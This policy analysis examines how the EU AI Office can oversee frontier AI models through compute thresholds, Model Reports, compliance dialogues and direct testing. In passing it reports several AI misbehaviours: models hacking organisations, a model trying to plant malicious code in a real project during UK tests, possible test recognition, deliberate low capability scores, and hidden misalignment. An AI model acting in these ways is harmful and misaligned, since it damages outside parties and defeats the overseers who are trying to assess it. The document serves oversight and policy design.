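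Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress when they trained small models with the public recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and left out both reinforcement learning and whatever the leading companies keep secret. Their result is a reason to doubt the exact speed of progress, but it does not show that the threshold still corresponds to the same level of capability.

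Evidence from inside Anthropic is consistent with Ho and colleagues. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their computing had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter there noted that the largest models could have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

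This is a problem for California and New York, whose laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Under SB 53, a Claude model below that threshold is not a "frontier model", however capable it is, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models, although Kaplan also wrote that many used considerably less than 10²⁶.

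The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, counted about 33 models above 10²⁵ in July 2025, while the Code's drafters had wanted the safety rules to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time. The gap is smaller than these numbers suggest because one provider can have several models. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would narrow it and match the American states but, given Kaplan's figures, would risk exempting some of the most capable models on the market along with some weak ones.

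### Measuring capability instead

A regulator could instead measure what a model can do. The research group Epoch AI uses the method of Ho and colleagues in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and a regulator could cover every model that scores within a set distance of the leading one. This would fit the Act's test, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the threshold would rise as the leading models improved.

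A capability score comes late, because the model must first be finished and run on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer. A single score also hides uneven abilities. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images. A model with a middling score could be unusually good at biology, which is what an official would most want to know. A company could also easily get a low score on purpose.

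Pretraining loss is available earlier. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a voluntary slowdown in which developers would agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. A regulator could use the same measure to decide which models to supervise.

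Pretraining loss would be a poor choice on its own because it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Companies could also manipulate the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such limits as one measure among several, but points out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

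Companies are also hard to compare, since OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. Another obstacle is how quickly loss can change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Reaching a limit 0.1 below the current value would have taken more than four years at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

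The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that officials can use it to decide where to look before there is anything to test. The provider knows its training compute in advance, can calculate it easily and would find it hard to hide, because large runs leave traces in chip orders and electricity bills. If a weak model falls above the threshold, its provider only has to send a notice and argue its case. Missing a capable model below the threshold is more serious, and only designation can correct it. It therefore makes sense to keep 10²⁵ as the trigger for notification and to test promising models below it often enough that designation becomes a real possibility. The Act already permits this. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and says in its guidelines that it will keep looking for other criteria.

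### What arrives, and when

Once the AI Office knows about a model, it collects the developer's documents. The Act itself requires some of them. The safety framework and the Model Report come from the Code, whose deadlines bind only signatories.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Providers of models past 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of crossing the line, or of knowing that the model will | The Commission |
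| Safety framework | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Final within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |
| Technical documentation | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | Ready by release | The AI Office, on request |
| Training-data summary | All providers | By release | The public |
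| Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | By release, or up to 15 days later with an interim report | The AI Office |
| Updated Model Report | The same signatories | At least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions | The AI Office, within five business days |

Suppose a signatory decides on 1 March 2027 to train the 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens and plans to release it on 1 September. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it does so on the last day, its framework must be final by 12 April, and the AI Office should have a copy by 19 April. The Model Report is due on 1 September. The Office therefore has more than four months before release to study the company's general plan, but may not see the case for this particular model until the day of release.

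The framework describes how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It defines tiers of risk, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached, and forecasts when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It also sets "trigger points" during development at which the company will run quick tests. Under the Code, the company chooses these points itself and can base them on dates or milestones, although Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as legal compute thresholds. The company must review the framework at least once a year after release, and earlier if an incident or a new capability casts doubt on it.

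Technical documentation covers the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use. Signatories record this in a standard form, which they keep for at least ten years. They also prepare related information for companies that build on the model. The AI Office receives the technical documentation only if it asks, and national authorities have to ask through the Office. The training-data summary is the only document in the table that every provider must publish, including providers of open-source models. It is mainly for copyright holders and researchers who want to know what data a model was trained on.

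The Model Report is the most useful document to a supervisor because the company has to argue a case in it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must state its remaining margin of safety and which foreseeable events would invalidate its argument. The company also describes its tests, its safeguards and the limits of those safeguards, and either links to reports by outside evaluators or justifies having none. Finally, it outlines its development plans for the next six months, including how it will use other AI systems in that work.

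For each relevant test, the company must include five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these to check whether the company's scoring is fair, but if one answer in ten showed something alarming, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time. Fifty samples would miss it only about half a percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so routinely for important tests.

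A new report is also due when something seriously undermines the old one, such as further training, new tools or a near miss. Serious incidents require separate reports. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the update before customers get the changed model. For other causes, the Code's only deadline is a reasonable time. The company can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not materially changed or it will release a more capable one within a month.

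Another exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains, and creates no materially different dangers. This avoids unnecessary work on small variants. However, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, but having no such reason is weaker evidence than an assessment.

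### Signatories and the others

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list the Commission published that August.

A company that does not sign the Code still has every duty under the Act. It must notify the Commission, document its models, publish the training-data summary, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect its models from theft. But it has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission judges whether they are. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its practices with each measure in the Code.

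Soder and Prović expected most providers to sign because other routes may bring closer scrutiny. Signatories also had an easier first year, since until August 2026 the AI Office treated those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A non-signatory does not have to write an update every six months or follow a fixed format, and officials may have to formally request facts that a signatory delivers unasked. These requests take staff time, which the AI Office lacks, so refusing to sign may be less of a disadvantage in practice than the guidelines imply.

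### Reading a risk report critically

Model Reports go to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. The closest public equivalent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company wrote under its own safety policy and published in August with parts removed. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version and published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

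Anthropic's argument is a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The next are that known misalignment would do little harm and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Later claims concern the safeguards that would limit the damage if these judgments were wrong.

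METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026. But it accepted the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because it trusted the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

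The difference matters because an argument from limited capability stops being valid as models improve. Officials who read only the conclusion would file the report as satisfactory. Reading the grounds would lead them to ask which test result would show that the models had become capable enough to worry about, and how soon the company would notice. Officials can raise this question under the Code, which requires a Model Report to identify the foreseeable events that would invalidate its reasoning.

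Anthropic bases its conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker findings, from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and tests of the finished models. It judges that each finding alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support the stronger conclusion only if they could fail separately. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the reassuring results from earlier models and from the current tests could both be wrong for the same reason.

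Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the published text would have trusted the monitoring too much. The AI Office's staff are closer to METR's position because they receive Model Reports unredacted, apart from what national security laws protect.

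METR's review also has limits. The reviewers worked only from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. METR had extensive private data for a companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the extra access produced a sharper finding. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

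METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. That concern is legitimate, and it is a good reason to have a public authority that can read such evidence in confidence. But the redactions also leave everyone else unable to check the conclusion.

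Full access does not solve the problem if the claims are vague. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. It also argues that good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to pass them. Asking the company questions helps to some extent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages in an earlier report. An official reading a Model Report will probably need to ask at least as many.

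Model Reports may also come too late for the danger that Anthropic takes most seriously. In its Risk Report, the company considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside Anthropic, where models help to build their successors. A Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market. The Commission counts some internal uses as reaching the market, such as those essential to a service for customers, but apparently not use purely for a company's own research. For a model used only for such research, the AI Office might have only the original notification, the framework and whatever the company mentioned in the six-month plan of an earlier report.

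## Holding regular talks with developers about compliance

Officials who read a Model Report closely will have questions that only the company can answer. The AI Office can raise these questions in an informal talk with the company or in a structured dialogue under the AI Act. If the questions concern the whole industry, it can raise them at a meeting of the companies that signed the Code of Practice.

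### Three kinds of talks

Since August 2025, the Office has held informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, to discuss how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them now that it can also enforce the rules. The Act has no article on these talks. Article 53 obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary, but it sets no specific penalty for skipping a meeting or giving too little detail. If talks fail, the Office can use its formal powers.

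The Act does, by contrast, provide for structured dialogues, which the Office may open before it formally requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, talks held before a request for access can cover the company's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Informal talks cover much the same subjects, but in a structured dialogue the company knows that the Office is considering using a particular power.

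The collective meetings take place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Code's signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before enforcement began. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office told the companies, among other things, that records of how customers use a model can supplement pre-release tests, and that companies must let copyright holders find out about the web crawlers that collect training data.

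The meeting also covered the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety frameworks. These clauses let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A collective meeting suits this subject because each company will accept a limit more readily if it hears its rivals being told the same thing. It is a poor place to discuss a flaw in one company's model, since nobody will describe such a flaw in front of competitors. CADE's account includes the topics and the Office's position but no company's view.

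### One round, from agenda to closure

The Act sets no procedure for the informal talks. Bank supervisors record each problem as a separate finding with a deadline, and the AI Office could do the same. For example, the company in the previous section whose model goes on sale on 1 September 2027 might have tested the model without the tools sold with it.

| Step | Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
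| Agenda | 20 September | Officials compare the Model Report with the product's manual. Customers get a web browser and a terminal for running code, but the company's hacking tests used neither. The officials put this on the agenda and send it to the company. |
| Questions | 27 September | At the meeting, they ask whether any test included the tools, why the others did not, and how much the company expects the tools to add. |
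| Evidence | 11 October | The company sends the test settings, the logs of all 40 hacking tasks and a list of the tools that customers get. |
| Finding | 18 October | Officials record the finding in writing. The company can add its objections. |
| Deadline | 15 November | The company reruns the 40 tasks with the tools and updates the Model Report. |
| Follow-up | 22 November | Officials choose ten of the new logs themselves and check that the tools worked during the test. |
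| Decision | 6 December | Officials close the finding or escalate it. |

The agenda for these talks comes from compliance documents. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so officials can go through the Code's measures with them one at a time. Officials can ask a company that has not signed about the gap analysis the Commission suggests it prepare.

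A useful finding makes specific statements that the company can dispute or correct. It might read: "The company measured the model's hacking ability without the browser and terminal that customers receive. The Code requires tests that match the expected use, including tools. The results therefore do not show that this risk is acceptable." If the officials wrote only that the company should improve its evaluation practices, it could satisfy them by writing a new policy document, without rerunning the test.

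Suppose the model solved 6 of the 40 tasks without tools and solves 22 with them. The company promised in its safety framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that solves half. The model now passes that threshold, so the company has to put those safeguards in place, as well as update its report, to close the finding. It also has to change its procedure so that it tests the next model with tools from the start.

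The company may reply that 40 tasks are too few to settle the matter. This is a fair objection, because a result of 22 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The officials can agree to a longer test if the stronger safeguards are in place while it runs. The company may also say that its terminal is harmless because it is sealed off from the internet. That would be a reason to test the model with a sealed terminal, but many customers will connect the model to their own tools anyway.

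An overworked authority is most likely to skip the follow-up. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. Reading ten logs is modest verification, but it would reveal a rerun in which the browser never loaded.

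If the company sends nothing by 15 November and has no good reason, the officials should invite it to a structured dialogue or send a formal request for information instead of scheduling another informal meeting about the same question.

### What an invitation does to the time limit

Under Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years to fine a provider for an infringement. If the infringement continues, the five years begin only when it stops. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, even if the provider declines it. A request for information, a request for access to a model or the opening of proceedings also restarts them.

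Suppose the company in the example ends its infringement on 15 November 2027, so that the Commission can fine it until November 2032. In November 2030 the Office learns that the company had run the tests with tools all along and hidden the results, and it sends an invitation. The Commission now has until November 2035. A second invitation in November 2034 would extend this to 2039, but the regulation caps the total at twice the original period, so the power to fine lapses in November 2037. (Time that a Commission decision spends before the EU's Court of Justice does not count.)

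Inviting a company to talks restarts the time limit, which makes it safer for officials to talk first. Otherwise, a company could attend every meeting and promise documents for years until the limit passed. The limit restarts whether or not the company accepts the invitation, so refusing doesn't help it run out the time.

The regulation's list of actions that restart the period does not include informal dialogues. But the list is open-ended and covers "any action" the Commission takes for the purpose of its investigation, so the Commission could argue that an informal talk counts. The company would answer that a routine talk is not part of an investigation. Officials who are running out of time should therefore send a formal invitation rather than rely on another informal meeting.

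### The first year of talks

When the providers' duties began in August 2025, the European Commission offered to work closely with them, especially with signatories, so that they could put models on the EU market "without delay". In its guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, it promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". The talks were thus meant from the start both to improve safety practices and to keep releases on schedule. These aims can conflict, most obviously when a question about a test comes up in the week before a launch.

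Those involved give different accounts of how the year went. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the AI Office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an AI Office official's complaint on 24 March that larger providers had hesitated to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

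Both accounts can be true, since officials can be accommodating while companies hold back. The complaint is more revealing because it also covered the training-data summary, which the law already required every provider of a new model to publish. If large companies hesitated over a document they had to publish, they probably held back more in voluntary private talks. The official had an interest in complaining a few months before the Office gained its powers, but the Commission's conduct in August supports the complaint.

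On 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of the companies contacted had not published the training-data summary or had ignored the Office's informal questions about copyright.

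Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. Skipping these requests rewards companies for talking and saves work for an office in which, by Agence Europe's count, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety. But informal answers carry much less legal risk for a company than answers to a formal request. Christoph had suggested sending requests to all the Code's signatories, to establish a baseline and expose gaps early. That seems the better policy, at least for a short list of basic questions, because a company that has been frank in the talks would lose little by repeating its answers formally.

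The clearest public case of talks leading to formal requests began with two security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. By 1 August the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a mid-October Euronews story summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

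Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January.

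The Office therefore moved from talks to formal requests in about two and a half months, and it did not treat the companies' cooperation as a substitute for answers. This is encouraging, but the incidents were already in the news. Outsiders do not know whether the Office moves as fast when an official finds a badly designed test in a confidential report and there is no press coverage to add pressure. They also do not know how many technical compliance dialogues took place in the first year, which companies took part or what they changed as a result.

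### Evidence from bank supervision

Bank supervisors have held private talks like these for much longer, and one of their failures is unusually well documented in public. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. That April the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, along with many of the supervisors' letters to the bank.

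The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Six of these, issued in November 2021, concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out withdrawals. Supervisors had also noticed in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations that the bank had weaknesses in managing the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a finding on this until November 2022. They were planning to lower the related rating when the bank collapsed. In August 2022 they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but they still had not delivered it seven months later.

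The talks uncovered much of what was wrong, and the failure came mainly afterwards. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The bank's assets had also tripled between 2019 and 2021, and its supervisors' picture of it was often out of date. AI companies change even faster. Seven months is longer than the six months between Model Report updates, so at this pace a model could be replaced before a finding about it was resolved.

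The bank's conduct also shows why officials have to check a fix. In April 2022 its managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which lowered its measured exposure to interest rates but not its actual exposure. A company that reruns a test with tools could do something similar by choosing easier tasks, so the officials in the example ask for the same 40 tasks.

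One bank's collapse cannot show whether supervision works in general, because nobody writes a review of the banks that fixed their problems and survived. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the general question in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). They could not simply compare closely watched banks with others, because supervisors spend more time on banks that already worry them.

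The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and each district's staff supervise the banks based there. Using records of how supervisors spent their time, Hirtle and colleagues found that the largest banks in a district get extra attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A mid-sized bank may be among the five largest in one district but would rank far lower in another. They therefore matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts and compared how the two groups performed.

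The top-ranked banks made safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which is relevant to the common complaint that supervision protects the public only by holding companies back.

The study measures supervisors' hours, which include inspections and analysis as well as talks, so it cannot show that conversation alone reduces risk. A bank that is prominent in its region may also be cautious for other reasons, such as its reputation with local politicians, although the matching removes the more obvious differences. Applying the findings to AI is harder still because bank supervisors know roughly what a safe bank looks like from long experience of failures, and AI officials have much less experience to draw on. Still, the study makes it reasonable to expect that more attention from competent officials will reduce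 risk, provided that they have enforcement powers, as bank supervisors do.

### Capture, and the case for privacy

The main objection to private talks is that they encourage regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Officials who meet the same people every month begin to share their view of what is reasonable and depend on them for information, and some hope to work for them later, so capture rarely requires bribery. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described examiners who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. One employee told him they could see the capture within three weeks of starting the job.

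Another weakness of the AI Office is that its mission includes promoting European AI. The best evidence on this kind of conflict again comes from banks. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The state examiners' leniency was related to costly outcomes, including more bank failures. They traced the difference partly to the states' greater concern for their local economies, and found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. By analogy, the AI Office may be most likely to be lenient towards European developers, whose success the Commission wants, rather than towards the American companies that hire the most AI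 specialists.

Private talks also leave no public record. If a company fixes a fault after a meeting, nobody outside learns that the fault existed, and other companies may repeat it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company fixed a fault or officials dropped the finding. Christoph warns that companies will notice if the first structured dialogues produce only vague assurances. They will know this well before the public does.

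Regulators still have good reasons to keep these talks private. A company will be franker about a weakness if its answer won't be made public. Some answers would be dangerous to publish, such as the wording that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Others are trade secrets, which officials have a legal duty to protect. A finding may also turn out to be wrong after publishing it has damaged the company.

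Bank supervisors keep their ratings secret partly because a bad one could start a run and destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. This reason does not apply to AI, because losing customers after a bad finding does not make a model more dangerous. The case for privacy in AI is therefore strongest for technical details and weakest for the fact that a company has an overdue finding.

Officials could keep most of this privacy and still reduce the risk of capture. The easiest step is to take minutes of every talk, recording who attended, what the officials asked and what the company promised. Even if the minutes stay confidential, a court, an auditor or a new member of staff can read them later. The European Commission did something similar while experts were drafting the Code in 2024. It held a workshop for providers under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what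 they hear but not who said it, and promised high-level minutes to everyone in the much larger drafting group.

Rotating officials is a more direct way to keep them from growing too close to a company. The European Central Bank appoints the coordinators of its bank supervision teams for three to five years. Rotation would be difficult for the AI Office, since an official may need a year to understand how one company trains and tests its models, and few colleagues could take over. The office could get part of the benefit by having a second official, who has never met with the company, read the record before anyone closes a finding. This reader would need only a few hours per finding, and would be well placed to notice that the company had supplied a policy document where the finding called for a test.

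The Parliament's 2023 proposal would have brought national authorities and other bodies into every meeting. It now looks more practical to have one or two members of the Commission's existing scientific panel attend the talks on serious findings. The panel is made up of independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms. According to the European Commission, each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, and the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Anyone attending the talks would have to be free of ties to the company, which may rule out some of the people who know its models best.

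Outsiders can also read the record without attending. The European Commission's implementing regulation already sets rules for showing confidential documents to a company that faces a fine. Named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the full file, if necessary on the Commission's premises, but may not share its contents with the company that hired them. The Commission could let an auditor inspect a sample of closed findings on similar terms.

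The public learns nothing from these steps, so the Office should also publish a regular summary. It could give the number of dialogues held, the number of findings opened, closed and overdue, the subjects they concerned, and the usual time to repair. The AI Office already reports on its enforcement work to the Act's Advisory Forum, which has commercial and non-commercial members and met on 16 November, so it must have some of these figures. But few companies make the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which one had, say, the only overdue finding on cybersecurity. The Office could delay the details by a year, by which time the company should have repaired the fault or replaced the model. If a finding were still open after a year, the Office would have to decide whether sparing the company embarrassment was a good enough reason to keep it secret.

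## Testing a model directly

Everything the AI Office learns from documents and talks depends on tests that the company designed and ran. The company in the previous section promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of its 40 hacking tasks. Suppose the model had instead solved 19 tasks in the rerun, one short of half, and the logs showed that the company had stopped every attempt after an hour. Officials could not learn from another document what the model would have done with ten hours per attempt, because nobody had run that test. They could ask the company to run it or run it themselves.

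### When the AI Office may test

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model on either of two grounds. The first covers any general-purpose model and applies when the information the Office has gathered under Article 91, its power to demand documents and answers, is not enough to judge whether the provider meets its duties. Papers that a company volunteered in an informal talk probably do not count as Article 91 information, so officials who expect to need a test should send a formal request early, even to a cooperative company.

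The other ground for testing is a systemic risk at EU level. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and officials do not have to request documents first. The Office typically acts on an alert from the scientific panel, but it can also start without one. On either ground, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board has no veto.

The Commission may soon face this choice with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose replies about last summer's hacking incidents it is still assessing. If the replies don't answer the main questions, it could use the compliance ground to test their models. According to Stanciuc, lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents themselves, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. That doubt matters less for a new test of a model already on the market, even if officials look for the same behaviour.

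### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel's 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on two grounds: they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground is useful when a provider has failed to notify the Commission. *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces both grounds.

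An alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons (ai-act-law.eu). A simple majority of the panel's members must also vote for it (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes, however many members take part. The official reason for the majority rule is that an alert can have serious consequences for a provider (Springlex, 2025).

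The panel therefore needs little evidence but many votes. Getting 31 people to agree, most of them academics with other jobs, could take too long when a danger is moving fast. If members have a suspicion but no majority, the panel can instead ask the Commission to request information from a provider, under a provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, if it substantiates the request.

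After an alert, the Commission may use its powers but does not have to. It can test a model with systemic risk even without an alert, so an alert mainly adds pressure, because officials would find it awkward to ignore a written warning from 31 experts. The panel is already working on the relevant risks. According to the European Commission, its special meeting in October covered the incidents in which developers lost control of models, AI that improves itself, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

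### What the testers can ask for

The European Commission can request access to a model with or without holding a structured dialogue first. To do so, it adopts a decision that states the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Under Article 2 of its implementing regulation, the Commission must also specify the technical means, the components of the model and the conditions of access, and it may set minimum speeds.

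How long a test takes depends partly on how fast officials can query the model. Suppose they run the 40 hacking tasks ten times each and allow 100 million tokens per attempt, the same allowance British government testers use for their hardest hacking tests. That makes 40 billion tokens, which would take almost four weeks through an interface that handles a million tokens a minute, but less than three days at ten million a minute. Without a rule on speed, a company could grant access too slow to be useful. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that materially impede the test.

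Article 2 lists several forms of access without ranking them. Ordered roughly from the least intrusive to the most, they give testers the following:

| Access | What testers can do | What they can learn that the access above would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The interface that customers use (an API) | Send requests and set tasks | The starting point: what customers can get the model to do, and what it refuses |
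| Internal access | Use versions without safeguards and, where the company keeps them, earlier versions and full records of the model's reasoning | Whether a refusal conceals a dangerous ability |
| Source code | Read the programs that train, run and filter the model | Which behaviour the training rewarded, and whether a filter covers all requests or only some |
| Weights | Run the model on other machines and train it further | How cheaply a thief could remove the safeguards, and what the model can do after practising a dangerous task |
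| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the servers and their settings | Who could copy the weights, and whether customers get the version that officials tested |
| Live internal state | Pause the model during a task, read its internal activity and alter it | Whether the model treats the task as a test, and what it does when testers suppress that recognition |

Access can include everything that the provider's own employees have, but it must be appropriate to the aim of the test. Officials who want to know whether customers can get weapon instructions from a model by rewording a request need only the interface. They would need more access to find out how good the instructions it refuses to give would be. If the model is open-weight, they can download the weights and start testing without any decision on access, though they would still have to ask for the training code.

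### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record what the testers do, as far as this is needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the testers' prompts would learn which dangers they were checking. It could then train the next version to handle those prompts and little else, and the testers would have to write a new test.

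Testers can also use logs to detect when a test goes wrong. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that models had acted outside their instructions during its hacking tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute had given the models internet access and switched off the misuse filters. It reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 such actions in ten runs. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and adds that the project's developer rejected the code.

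The institute found no resulting harm. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, and it is building real-time monitoring into its future tests. The AI Office should have such monitoring before it runs its first test of this kind. If the Office has the provider's logs switched off, its testers may be the only people who can notice an attack on an outsider.

### Outside experts and company secrets

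The Commission can appoint independent experts to run a test on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the quickest route.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, management, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers earlier appointments by the Commission and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

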